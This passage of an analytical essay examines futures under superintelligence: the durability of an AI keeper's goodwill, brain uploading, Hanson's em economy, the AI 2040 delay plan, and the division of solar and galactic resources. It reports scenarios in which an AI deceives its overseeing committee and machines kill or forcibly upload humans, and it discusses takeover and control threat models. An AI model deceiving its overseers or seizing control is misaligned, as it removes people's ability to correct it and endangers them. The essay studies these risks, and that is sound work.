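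Pettit's theory fits the gradual route less well, since a set of markets and automated offices may have no will of its own. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar point about superintelligence. Humans obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced by them, and a superintelligence could likewise set the conditions of human life without making people's decisions for them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI, unlike the laws of physics, might change how it treats people.

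Those who think welfare is what counts would ask how well people's lives go, not who has power over them. Most people already live under powers they can't steer. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimates that about 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. In a large democracy, one vote almost never decides an election. Thomas Simpson argues against Pettit in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that even citizens of Pettit's ideal state depend on their neighbours, who could always band together against them. If people can live good lives under these conditions, longer and healthier lives under a benevolent AI might be a great improvement, especially for the very poor.

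One difference is that people today who can't steer their government individually can sometimes do so together. Peasants and factory workers have brought down regimes that none of them could have influenced alone. A kept humanity would lose this collective power permanently.

The approving creatures in *AI 2027* are also a problem for the welfare view. If they are as happy as they look, this view gives no reason to object to their lives, and a keeper that wanted as much happiness as possible might prefer them to humans, who are harder to please. Many people will think something has gone wrong even if every creature is content. Welfare may include more than contentment, such as knowledge, achievement and real choices, but then the keeper must provide those too, and real choices are difficult to provide to those it controls.

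In practice, the two sides agree more than this suggests. Someone who cares only about welfare still has reason to fear a master, because the welfare of people who can't defend themselves depends on the master staying kind.

### What would keep the keeper's goodwill fixed?

Hinton answers that a caring AI would not want to stop caring. Most superintelligent mothers, he said, wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, "because they don't want us to die". This is Omohundro's argument that an agent protects its goals, used here as a reason for hope. It works best if the AI values people for their own sake. An AI that kept people as servants, or to impress aliens, would have no reason to preserve its kindness once the servants became useless or no aliens appeared. Hinton also said only that "most" mothers would keep the instinct, and the others might be a danger if they were powerful.

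The essay on permanent disempowerment adds that goodwill lasts indefinitely only if the AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unwanted changes in their own values and those of all their descendants. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that preventing such changes is technically feasible. Computers can store a description of a set of values without error, keep copies in many places and check them against each other. An institution run by AIs could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

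The keeper's goodwill would still have to be extremely reliable. If it has a constant chance p of failing each year, it survives N years with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For at least an even chance of lasting a million years, p must be no more than about one in 1.4 million. One failure is enough, because if the keeper kills everyone, its later goodwill cannot help them. But the risk need not stay constant. If it were 1% in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total risk over all time would be only about 2%, most of it in the first few centuries.

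Having several AI keepers instead of one could increase or reduce the risk to humanity. If any one of a thousand independent AIs could destroy humanity, each would have to be about a thousand times as reliable as a single keeper to keep the overall risk the same. If the others could restrain one that turned hostile, the danger would be much smaller, unless they all had the same flaw.

A commenter on the essay calls the arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium", because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. That would not be true of AIs that gave each aim a fixed share of their resources. They would keep humanity if their concern for it were worth anywhere between a trillionth and a tenth of the universe, a range of a hundred billion to one. For AIs that maximised a single total, a new use for the same resources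 could easily end the arrangement.

Copying an AI's values perfectly doesn't settle what they mean, either. After a million years, an AI with an unchanged instruction to look after humans would have to decide whether their much altered descendants still counted as human. Or it might prevent humans from changing, to avoid the question. If the original instruction contained a mistake, such as treating signs of approval as proof that people were doing well, the safeguards against drift would preserve that too, and people would have no way to make the AI correct it.

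## Could people survive as uploads?

An upload needs no air, food or living space, so uploading can seem the easiest way to keep humanity in existence. Making an upload requires whole brain emulation, which nobody has yet done for any animal. Better engineering can't settle some of the doubts about whether a person would survive the process.

The roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides uploading into three steps. First, machines scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections. Software then turns the scan into a working model by tracing each cell and estimating how it responds to the others. Finally, a computer runs the model and links it to a real or simulated body. Engineers would need to know how the brain's parts affect each other and copy those parts at a fine enough scale, but they wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces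 thoughts.

An emulation must also work by the same internal causes as the brain, rather than just imitate it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if you asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

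### What researchers can scan, model and run

A detailed scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers also need recordings from living brains to learn how the neurons behave. The table shows their progress so far, based mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues.

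| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings from living animals | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons | Basic behaviours, for seconds at a time |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of a male and a female brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
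| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, twice a second | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Tests of brain-sized networks with simplified biology |

Research on the worm shows that a wiring map alone achieves little. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but forty years later no model reproduces its full behaviour, and none includes the neuropeptides, a large family of chemical signals. Electron microscopes reveal the shape of a connection between neurons but very little about its molecules, which help determine how strongly it acts.

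Recordings can't fill this gap for mammals, because nobody knows how to record every neuron in a living mouse, let alone a person. So engineers would have to infer what each cell does from how it looks. Some evidence suggests they could. In mouse cortex, the size of a connection predicts its strength. In zebrafish, a model built from one larva's brainstem correctly predicted how different groups of neurons in twenty other larvae respond to eye position.

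That success with other fish is more encouraging for neuroscience than for uploading, because it shows that the map captured something all the fish have in common. An upload of a particular person has to capture what is unique to that person, such as memories.

The amount of work is a separate obstacle. Software traces neurons automatically but makes mistakes, and a person needs about 40 hours to correct the local branches of one difficult mouse neuron. By early 2025, people had corrected fewer than 2% of the neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse brain. One AI system reportedly makes this checking 84 times faster on good images. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of today's best electron microscopes. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take around 100,000 microscopes. A superintelligence would presumably build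 better ones, but to upload everyone it would still have to scan eight billion brains.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026, a video showed a virtual fruit fly walking up to slices of banana, stopping to clean itself and then eating, with a flickering model of its brain alongside. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company run by Michael Andregg, made the fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it.

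Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and does not explain the 91%. The brain model contains about 140,000 very simple neurons. Each adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals such as taste and touch to the brain model. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and converts their activity into orders such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies turn those orders into movements. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They call the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. The model also lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

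*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an online critique, argues that three rules could replace the entire brain model: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, since the body can already do all three. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's model includes none of them.

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment described in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Her team connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to the virtual body of a fly and trained another network to translate between them. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Only the translating network had learned anything, so a random network of neurons might have worked as well as the worm's.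 The parallel with Eon isn't exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used this kind of training to join its parts, while Eon describes links chosen by hand. Either way, realistic movement is poor evidence that a simulated brain works like a real one.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded to The Transmitter that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and that another adviser, the economist Robin Hanson, reposted his comment. The foundation Carboncopies has since called for agreed definitions and tests.

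Before Eon attached it to a body, the brain model did predict which neurons respond to sugar or touch, using little more than the wiring and the type of each connection. An uploaded fly would also have to be able to learn, and to respond to new situations as the original fly would have, but Eon's fly can do neither.

### The power bill for eight billion uploads

An upload's power use depends on how much biological detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. The table uses four of their estimates and is based on the same chip as before, which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 700 watts.

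| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations a second | Power per person | Power for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 5.6 × 10¹² W |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each connection | 10¹⁸ | 700 kW | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ W |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small parts of each cell | 10²² | 7 GW | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ W |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 7,000 GW | 5.6 × 10²² W |

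At level 3, everybody alive could run on about a quarter of the world's present energy use, but at level 5 they would need over 300 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The consensus at the 2007 workshop was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, so level 3, the only level in the table that present energy use could support, is coarser than most of the experts thought sufficient. One of them, John Fiala, thought capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least level 4.

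For comparison, suppose that a person with a body in a comfortable space habitat uses 10 kilowatts, four times today's world average. Eight billion people would then need 8 × 10¹³ watts. On today's chips, an upload uses less than this only if it needs fewer than

10,000 W ÷ (7 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

which falls between levels 3 and 4. A newer estimate points to the expensive side of that line. Zanichelli and colleagues reckon that a mouse brain made of simplified neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom give the mouse a thousandth as many connections as a human, so the same method suggests 10¹⁷ for a person, or 70 kilowatts.

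Better chips would help only up to a point. For a level 5 emulation to use no more power than a body in a habitat, each operation could use at most 10⁻¹⁸ joules, 700,000 times less than now but still some 350 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. At level 6, each operation could use only 10⁻²¹ joules, about a third of that minimum. So if a mind depends on the brain's chemistry in that much detail, no ordinary computer at room temperature could run one on less power than a body in a habitat, though reversible or much colder computers might.

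The figure of 700 watts is also optimistic for level 3. Even this coarse model needs 50 terabytes of memory, which would fill more than 170 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, so the chips might be idle much of the time while data is moved. An upload would also need a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world takes several hundred trillion operations a second and a simulated body about a hundred trillion more. Together these would add roughly half to the computation needed for the brain at level 3, though people who lived together could share a virtual world.

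Uploads, unlike bodies, can save power by running slowly. A level 4 upload running at one-seventieth of normal speed would use the same power as a body, but the person would experience only one year for every seventy that passed. Uploads could also travel as data. A level 5 brain fits into about 10¹⁶ bytes, and a link carrying a trillion bits a second could send that in less than a day.

These differences hardly matter to an AI with a Dyson swarm. Keeping everyone in a biological body would take about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output, and even running everyone as level 6 uploads would take only one part in 6,800. Greenblatt guesses that uploads would need at most about a thousand times fewer resources than bodies, and possibly no fewer. He also expects scanning to save little time, so an AI would have little reason to insist on turning people into software.

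### Would anybody be at home?

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation that had your memories and skills and behaved exactly as you would would still leave two separate questions open: whether it has any experiences, and whether it is you. They set both aside to concentrate on the engineering, as do Zanichelli and colleagues.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the right software would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so your behaviour never changes. If chips can't support experience, either your experience vanishes when the surgeons replace some particular neuron, or it fades gradually while you keep insisting that colours look as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that experience depends on how a system is organised,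 whatever it is made of.

A sceptic can accept that the patient's experience would fade as chips replaced neurons. The chips would produce the same words as the neurons did, so the patient would report seeing bright colours whether or not they still experienced them. Even if chips wired up like neurons would be conscious, software might not be. On an ordinary computer, one processor does the work of many neurons in turn, so its physical causal structure differs from a brain's. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, consciousness depends on that structure. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore think that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it ran a perfect simulation of a human brain.

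John Searle put a simpler version of the doubt in 1980, remarking that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched. The usual reply is that a simulated calculation gives a real answer. The disagreement is about whether a mind is more like a storm or a calculation, and no proposed experiment would clearly decide it. Asking the upload won't help, because an accurate emulation of someone who believes she is conscious will say that she is.

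### Would the upload be you?

Even a conscious upload might be somebody new. Suppose a future scanner doesn't damage the brain, and Anna is still sitting in the clinic when her upload wakes in a virtual garden. If a nurse pinches Anna, the upload feels nothing. They are two people, so it is hard to see how the upload could be Anna. Destructive scanning creates the same upload but kills Anna, and her death doesn't seem like something that could turn the upload into her.

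In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers sets this argument against one based on gradual replacement, the method of Moravec's robot surgeon. If doctors replaced 1% of Anna's brain each month with working electronics, she would presumably survive the first month and each month after that. After a little over eight years, her whole brain would be artificial. If she survived every step, she would survive the whole process. The doctors could then speed up the replacement to days or seconds, making it hardly different from destructive scanning.

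Each argument sounds reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions. The gradual argument is weak because small steps can add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. The argument about the two Annas is weaker if survival can depend on what else exists. The upload would then be Anna as long as nobody else had a better claim to be her. Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but much less sure about sudden destructive uploading. The distinction matters in practice because an AI trying to store eight billion people quickly would be unlikely to choose the gradual method.

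Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically continuous with you, even if that person isn't strictly you. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of your brain into two bodies. Two people wake up, each with your memories and character. You can't be both of them, because they are two different people, and there is no reason why you should be one and not the other. So strictly speaking you no longer exist. Parfit thought it would still be a mistake to think this as bad as death, since all that has gone wrong is that you have two successors instead of one.

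On Parfit's view, a good upload could be about as good as ordinary survival, and making two would do no harm beyond practical disputes, such as who owns the house. But his examples involve biological people, and if software has no experiences, an upload would not continue anyone's mental life.

Others hold that a human being is a living animal, a view Eric Olson defends in *The Human Animal* (1997). If they are right, people probably could not survive as uploads, because an animal can't be transferred as data. Gradually replacing the brain might at best leave the animal alive with an artificial organ in its head. If a technician then moved the program to another computer, the animal would not move with it.

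In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, about 54% of the philosophers who answered the question on uploading accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death, and about 27% that it is survival. Opinion was almost evenly divided on a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a copy out of new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. Both procedures destroy the original, so the difference suggests that many philosophers doubt that software in particular could preserve a person, though fewer people answered the question about uploading. About 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious.

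The survey measures opinion in one profession, and philosophers have no special instrument for detecting minds. Still, the doubts multiply. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the upload will be conscious, and a 50% chance that a conscious upload would be a continuation of her, has only a

0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

chance of surviving, even if the engineering is perfect. That is an excellent offer to a dying patient but a terrible one to a healthy person whose body could live in a habitat for 10 kilowatts.

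### Uploading without consent

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robots kill people and then scan their brains without their consent. Greenblatt's definition of death includes such unwanted uploading, and also storing copies that nobody ever runs. But he doesn't count uploading as death if people agree to it, or would agree after thinking about it.

It could be hard to tell whether people had consented to being uploaded. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into a choice between dying, living in a basic shelter and living a far richer life as software. Most would probably choose the software, but the AI would have arranged the alternatives. It might also upload people without asking because it correctly predicted that they would be content afterwards. Only the uploads could then give their opinion. If Anna dies in the scanner and her upload says that it doesn't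 mind, it may be forgiving the death of somebody else. If the AI can edit the upload, it can also make the upload say that it doesn't mind.

Another reader thought that many people, including religious believers who expect their souls to live on, would find all this more frightening than ordinary death. A policy of uploading everybody to save them would override these people's own views about what counts as saving them.

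In the worst case, software isn't conscious and an AI with good intentions ends human experience by uploading everyone. Nobody would notice the mistake, because the uploads would still hold conversations, raise simulated children and thank the AI. An AI that cared about people but was unsure whether software could be conscious would have a strong reason to leave everyone in their bodies, especially since uploading them would save so few resources.

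### Hanson's economy of copies

Once people are software, anyone who controls a copy can make more. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out how competition would affect such people, whom he calls "ems". He assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of AI can do most human work, and that no strong world authority limits copying.

Wages then fall to the cost of running an em. If employers pay $20 an hour for a task and the computer that runs the worker costs $1 an hour, it is profitable to keep copying the worker until the wage has dropped to about $1. Human populations can also grow when wages are high, but it takes twenty years to raise a worker and perhaps a few minutes to copy one.

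An employer who can copy anybody will copy the best, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from at most a few hundred unusually productive people. They form clans of near-identical members who trust one another and work nearly all the time. Many ems are copies made for a few hours' work, and they end or retire to a much slower speed when the job is done. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy doubles every month or so, and the era may last only a year or two, though a typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more. Ordinary humans can't compete for work, so they live on their investments if they have any. Hanson admits that those without may starve.

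The wage argument depends heavily on how detailed an emulation must be. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a level 3 emulation at human speed costs 7 cents an hour. For level 4 it costs $70 an hour, more than three times what a typical American manual worker earns, and running a level 4 emulation a thousand times faster would take the output of a large power station. Copies can drive wages down as Hanson describes only if chips improve a great deal or coarse models are enough.

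The most common criticism is that Hanson has the order of events wrong. AI has advanced much faster than emulation, and after superintelligence nobody would need to copy a lawyer to get legal work done. Machines designed for the job would undercut ems, just as he expected ems to undercut humans. Uploads would then live on property or charity, and his account of their working lives wouldn't apply.

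Bryan Caplan, another economist at Hanson's university, objected that employers would select for docility as well as skill and would end up with slaves. If free ems earn only enough to keep running, an employer would gain little by owning ems instead of paying them. But the difference would matter greatly to the ems, because a slave can't refuse to be copied, altered or deleted.

A deeper worry is that selection would change the ems themselves, as well as determine who gets copied. An em that replaced its daydreaming, or its fondness for music, with something more productive would outcompete one that didn't. Bostrom fears that this could continue until nothing conscious remained, leaving a marvellously complex economy that benefits nobody, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Hanson expects ems to stay recognisably human because brains are too tangled for much useful editing.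 That may be true during a year or two of clumsy early experiments, but it is hard to believe once there is also a superintelligence.

Part of Hanson's argument still holds despite these objections, because copying strains resources even if nobody works. If eight billion level 3 uploads doubled their number every month by copying themselves, they would fill a Dyson swarm's entire computing capacity in less than four years. Uploads would therefore have to limit their numbers far sooner than people with bodies, and they would need some way to stop the few who refused.

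## What if humans stay in charge?

If people kept control of superintelligence, or of whether to build it, they would have to decide among themselves how to divide the sunlight and the asteroids. The engineering would be much the same as in the darker scenarios, but the hardest problems would be political. In the most detailed recent scenario of this kind, people first delay superintelligence for ten years.

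### Waiting until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a second scenario, *AI 2040*. It sets out Plan A, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the agreement. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Together they control the few factories that make AI chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of all chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The plan doesn't wait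 longer partly for this reason, and partly because arms control treaties tend to collapse eventually and better chips and methods would one day allow small groups to train dangerous systems in secret.

From the early 2030s, both countries let AI improve at the same agreed rate and make it available to the whole world. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best humans. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment, in data centres with network connections so slow that smuggling one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

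Industry grows fast, but only in special zones that all the parties monitor. Otherwise it could start another arms race. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

Most people no longer have jobs. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People receive a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This 64-fold increase is much faster than the economy's growth because the plan ties the dividend to the production of computing power. It doesn't mean that people get 64 times as much food or housing.

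In the story, governments give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned. Politicians still make policy, but if one attempts a coup and orders a nuclear strike, the AIs refuse. Humans would then stay in charge only as long as the AIs' values remained sound, because AIs that can refuse a mad order could also refuse a sensible one. The AIs start building superintelligence soon afterwards, though Astral Codex Ten would let them wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

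### Is the growth believable?

James Pethokoukis, an American policy writer who strongly favours economic growth, doubts the economics of *AI 2040*. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) recalls a courtroom principle that jurors may disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness lies about one important fact. He proposes a similar rule for scenarios with a plainly absurd premise. He argues that even readers who accept *AI 2040*'s technological forecasts should find its economic argument weak, so he also doubts the policy advice built on it.

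The scenario's economic growth is extremely fast, near the optimistic end of the published estimates. According to a footnote that a reader quotes below the AI Futures Project's announcement, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI and robots. That takes 7.6 doublings, or one every 16 months. If the first takes three years, in line with Binder's estimate, the rest must average less than 13 months each. Binder's model can reach that speed, but only with better methods than those of 2017 or with hardly any consumption.

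Astral Codex Ten refers doubters to a supplement on economics and concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, its author is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. That is a reasonable defence of the chip agreement, because the agreement is meant to prevent danger and doesn't need 200-fold growth. Other parts of the plan depend much more on growth. The plan's political appeal is that there will be enough wealth to satisfy everybody, so slower growth would give voters less reason to support the delay.

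Growth on that scale would also strain the Earth's environment. If energy use rose 200-fold as well, waste heat alone would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 kelvin, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. Even a cautious society might therefore want to move industry into space.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that governments could quickly redirect to building superintelligence if the agreement failed. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions from the scenario's own team, Larsen (2026) accepts this as a reason to study versions that limit the chips themselves. Larsen also lists an indefinite halt among the rival plans worth working out, and says the team is especially unsure how American government would work after such a transition. One reader of the announcement doubts that private companies would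 still own the technology, arguing that a government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would take them over.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has a happier ending as well as the one in which nearly everyone dies. In this "slowdown" ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials discovers that its most advanced AI has been deceiving it. The committee shuts the system down, goes back to an older model and builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read. The committee still has an obedient superintelligence in 2028, and by 2030 people are starting to settle the solar system.

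The AIs in this ending obey, but only a handful of people give the orders. In the scenario, the committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but this arrangement can't last because the public will eventually demand control of the AIs. The committee must then either give up its power or end democracy. As Pethokoukis notes, *AI 2027* warns that the members "could rely on fully loyal ASIs to maintain their power" (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). Such machines would never desert them, as soldiers and officials might.

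Plan A partly addresses this. Under it, two rival governments inspect each other's data centres, and people everywhere have years to use and understand the AIs before anybody builds a stronger one. That would make it harder for a small group to seize control unnoticed. But the two governments could still agree to share power and exclude everyone else.

### A share of the Sun

If everybody alive received an equal share of the Sun's output, each person would have

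3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ W

which is over two thousand times the energy that the whole world uses today.

Abundance can end poverty without giving people any security. Suppose one owner took all but a billionth of the sun's light and everyone else split the remainder equally. Each of them would still have about 48 megawatts, some 19,000 times what the average person uses now. But the owner would have a billion times as much as all of them together, and if the owner decided to take the rest, the others could not stop it.

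The epilogue to *AI 2040* extends the question to other galaxies. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team moved this material out of the main story because it feared auctions for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. If about four billion galaxies are within reach, each person's equal share is half a galaxy, or roughly 50 billion stars. Everyone would receive a claim they could sell. The scenario's supplement on space also discusses releasing the resources slowly, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

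*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would buy up the claims and create a permanent underclass, even if its members were wealthy by today's standards. People have limited use for a bigger house but can always use more years of life. Those living as software would need energy to keep running, so somebody with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens were given shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It proposes banning all sales of the claims, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations could correct mistakes.

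But Russians sold cheaply partly because they were poor, and people with a dividend of $1.6 million would be under less pressure to sell. In an online discussion of the scenario, *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. The commenter worries more about giving large parts of the universe to religious and other fanatics. The scenario bans slavery and torture, but a believer could still tell an AI to keep a whole community faithful forever. One of the scenario's writers replied to another critic that AIs should mostly settle such philosophical questions. He agreed that making them competent enough might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

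Another essay, *On owning galaxies*, rejects the premise that today's property rights would survive superintelligence. A share certificate has value only if whoever holds power respects it. Any plan to divide the Sun or the galaxies therefore has to prevent any one party from becoming strong enough to ignore it.

### The advantage of starting first

Some writers on space governance divide the competition for the long-term future into three stages. First, someone might come to dominate the Earth with superior AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and then to other stars. They argue that the second stage matters much more than the third, because whoever controls a swarm could use its power to launch faster ships and obstruct everyone else's. A rival that went straight for another star would therefore probably lose.

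How much a head start is worth depends on the doubling time. Imagine two countries with 60% and 40% of the world's industry that expand into space at the same rate until they have taken all the sunlight. If they start on the same day, they end up with 60% and 40% of it. If the larger one starts three doublings earlier, its share is

(60 × 8) ÷ (60 × 8 + 40) ≈ 92%

With yearly doubling, that takes a lead of three years. With monthly doubling, three months is enough.

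Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* leaves open whether a country could turn 60% of world output into more than 90% of the solar system. If it couldn't, expanding into space might let a dominant country stay dominant, but wouldn't help it become dominant. The leader might widen the gap by building solar collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade everybody else's. Others could respond by building closer still, until the heat was too much for the machinery.

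It might also try to keep rivals on the ground. A Forethought podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether America could use interceptors in orbit to stop other countries from launching. Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking the satellites, or by attacking launch sites. Debris would be less useful for blocking launches than people often suppose. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* argues that even a fairly severe chain of collisions in orbit would add little to the cost of launching through the debris into outer space, if we ignore the value of the cargo.

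The strongest reason to doubt a runaway lead is that technology spreads. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to stop others from copying its technology. A government with self-copying machines would also be foolish to wait three years while its rival used the same technology. But a rival might not see the danger in time. The first collectors could power an asteroid mine, so a company could begin a swarm without appearing to do anything unusual or necessarily breaking the law.

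### What space law covers

More than 110 countries, including all the major space powers, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use. Article II rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or by any other means, so no country can legally annex Mercury. The rules also apply to private companies, because states must authorise and supervise what their companies do.

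The treaty doesn't mention mining. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the material they extract from asteroids, and several other countries have similar laws. Under the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles that dozens of countries have signed since 2020, extraction isn't in itself national appropriation. This treats mining like fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison works well for a few tonnes of ice, but it is harder to apply to mining Mercury until nothing remains, because a crew that caught every fish would have taken most of what made the ocean valuable.

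Even small mines could cause disputes. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) points out that the Accords do little to settle conflicts between scientists and miners over ice in the Moon's polar craters. *Toward an equitable governance of space resources* (Dede, 2025) also finds persistent gaps in the international rules.

A swarm is even harder to classify. A collector in orbit around the Sun occupies no ground, and spacecraft have used sunlight for decades without anyone objecting. Lawyers could argue that a country that caught all the light had appropriated the Sun by using it, but the treaty doesn't say how much use is too much, and no international court has authority over every country. A launched object stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, and its owner keeps whatever it builds on a celestial body. The treaty doesn't limit how much it may build,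 even if it is a machine that copies itself. A country can also leave the treaty a year after giving notice, and its industry might have doubled by then.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that rules for space matter because unowned resources could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one. Such rules will probably be easiest to agree on before anybody knows who would win, because afterwards the leader would have little reason to sign.

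Any rules would also need enforcement, which is extremely slow between stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a suggestion from *AI 2040*. Every probe that left the solar system would carry an AI strong enough to control the colony the probe founded. The AI would prevent people from seizing others' resources, causing suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that could destroy other civilisations. The colonists could otherwise live as they liked.

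The proposal acknowledges that this would make any mistake in the rules very hard to correct. If every AI were identical, one bug could affect them all, but more varied designs would increase the chance that at least one was faulty. The people who proposed the idea would probably oppose it without a guarantee that the AIs would enforce only the narrow rules. That guarantee would be hard to provide, because it would require solving much of the alignment problem first.

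### Keeping the Earth as a reserve

If people could agree on how to govern space, they might choose to leave the Earth alone. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has proposed moving heavy industry into orbit and keeping the Earth for homes and light industry. Others would go further and protect most of the planet as wilderness. People could easily spare the sunlight. If it were divided equally among eight billion people, a hole in the swarm wide enough to give the Earth normal daylight would use the shares of about 110,000 of them.

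The promise would be hard to keep while everything around the reserve grew. In 2019 the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that humanity should use at most one-eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. Once use reached that limit, three more doublings would consume everything. People would have about 60 years to stop if use grew 3.5% a year, but only three years if it doubled annually. Inhabitants of an Earth reserve would also depend on a far stronger economy outside, so they might not be able to defend the boundary if outsiders changed their minds.

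### What would people do all day?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that humanity has avoided all these dangers and asks what would be left to do. He distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In the first, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with hobbies, exercise and family life. In the second, people have no practical reason to do most of those things either. A drug keeps you fit without exercise, software chooses better furniture than you would, and a robot may be better than you at looking after your child.

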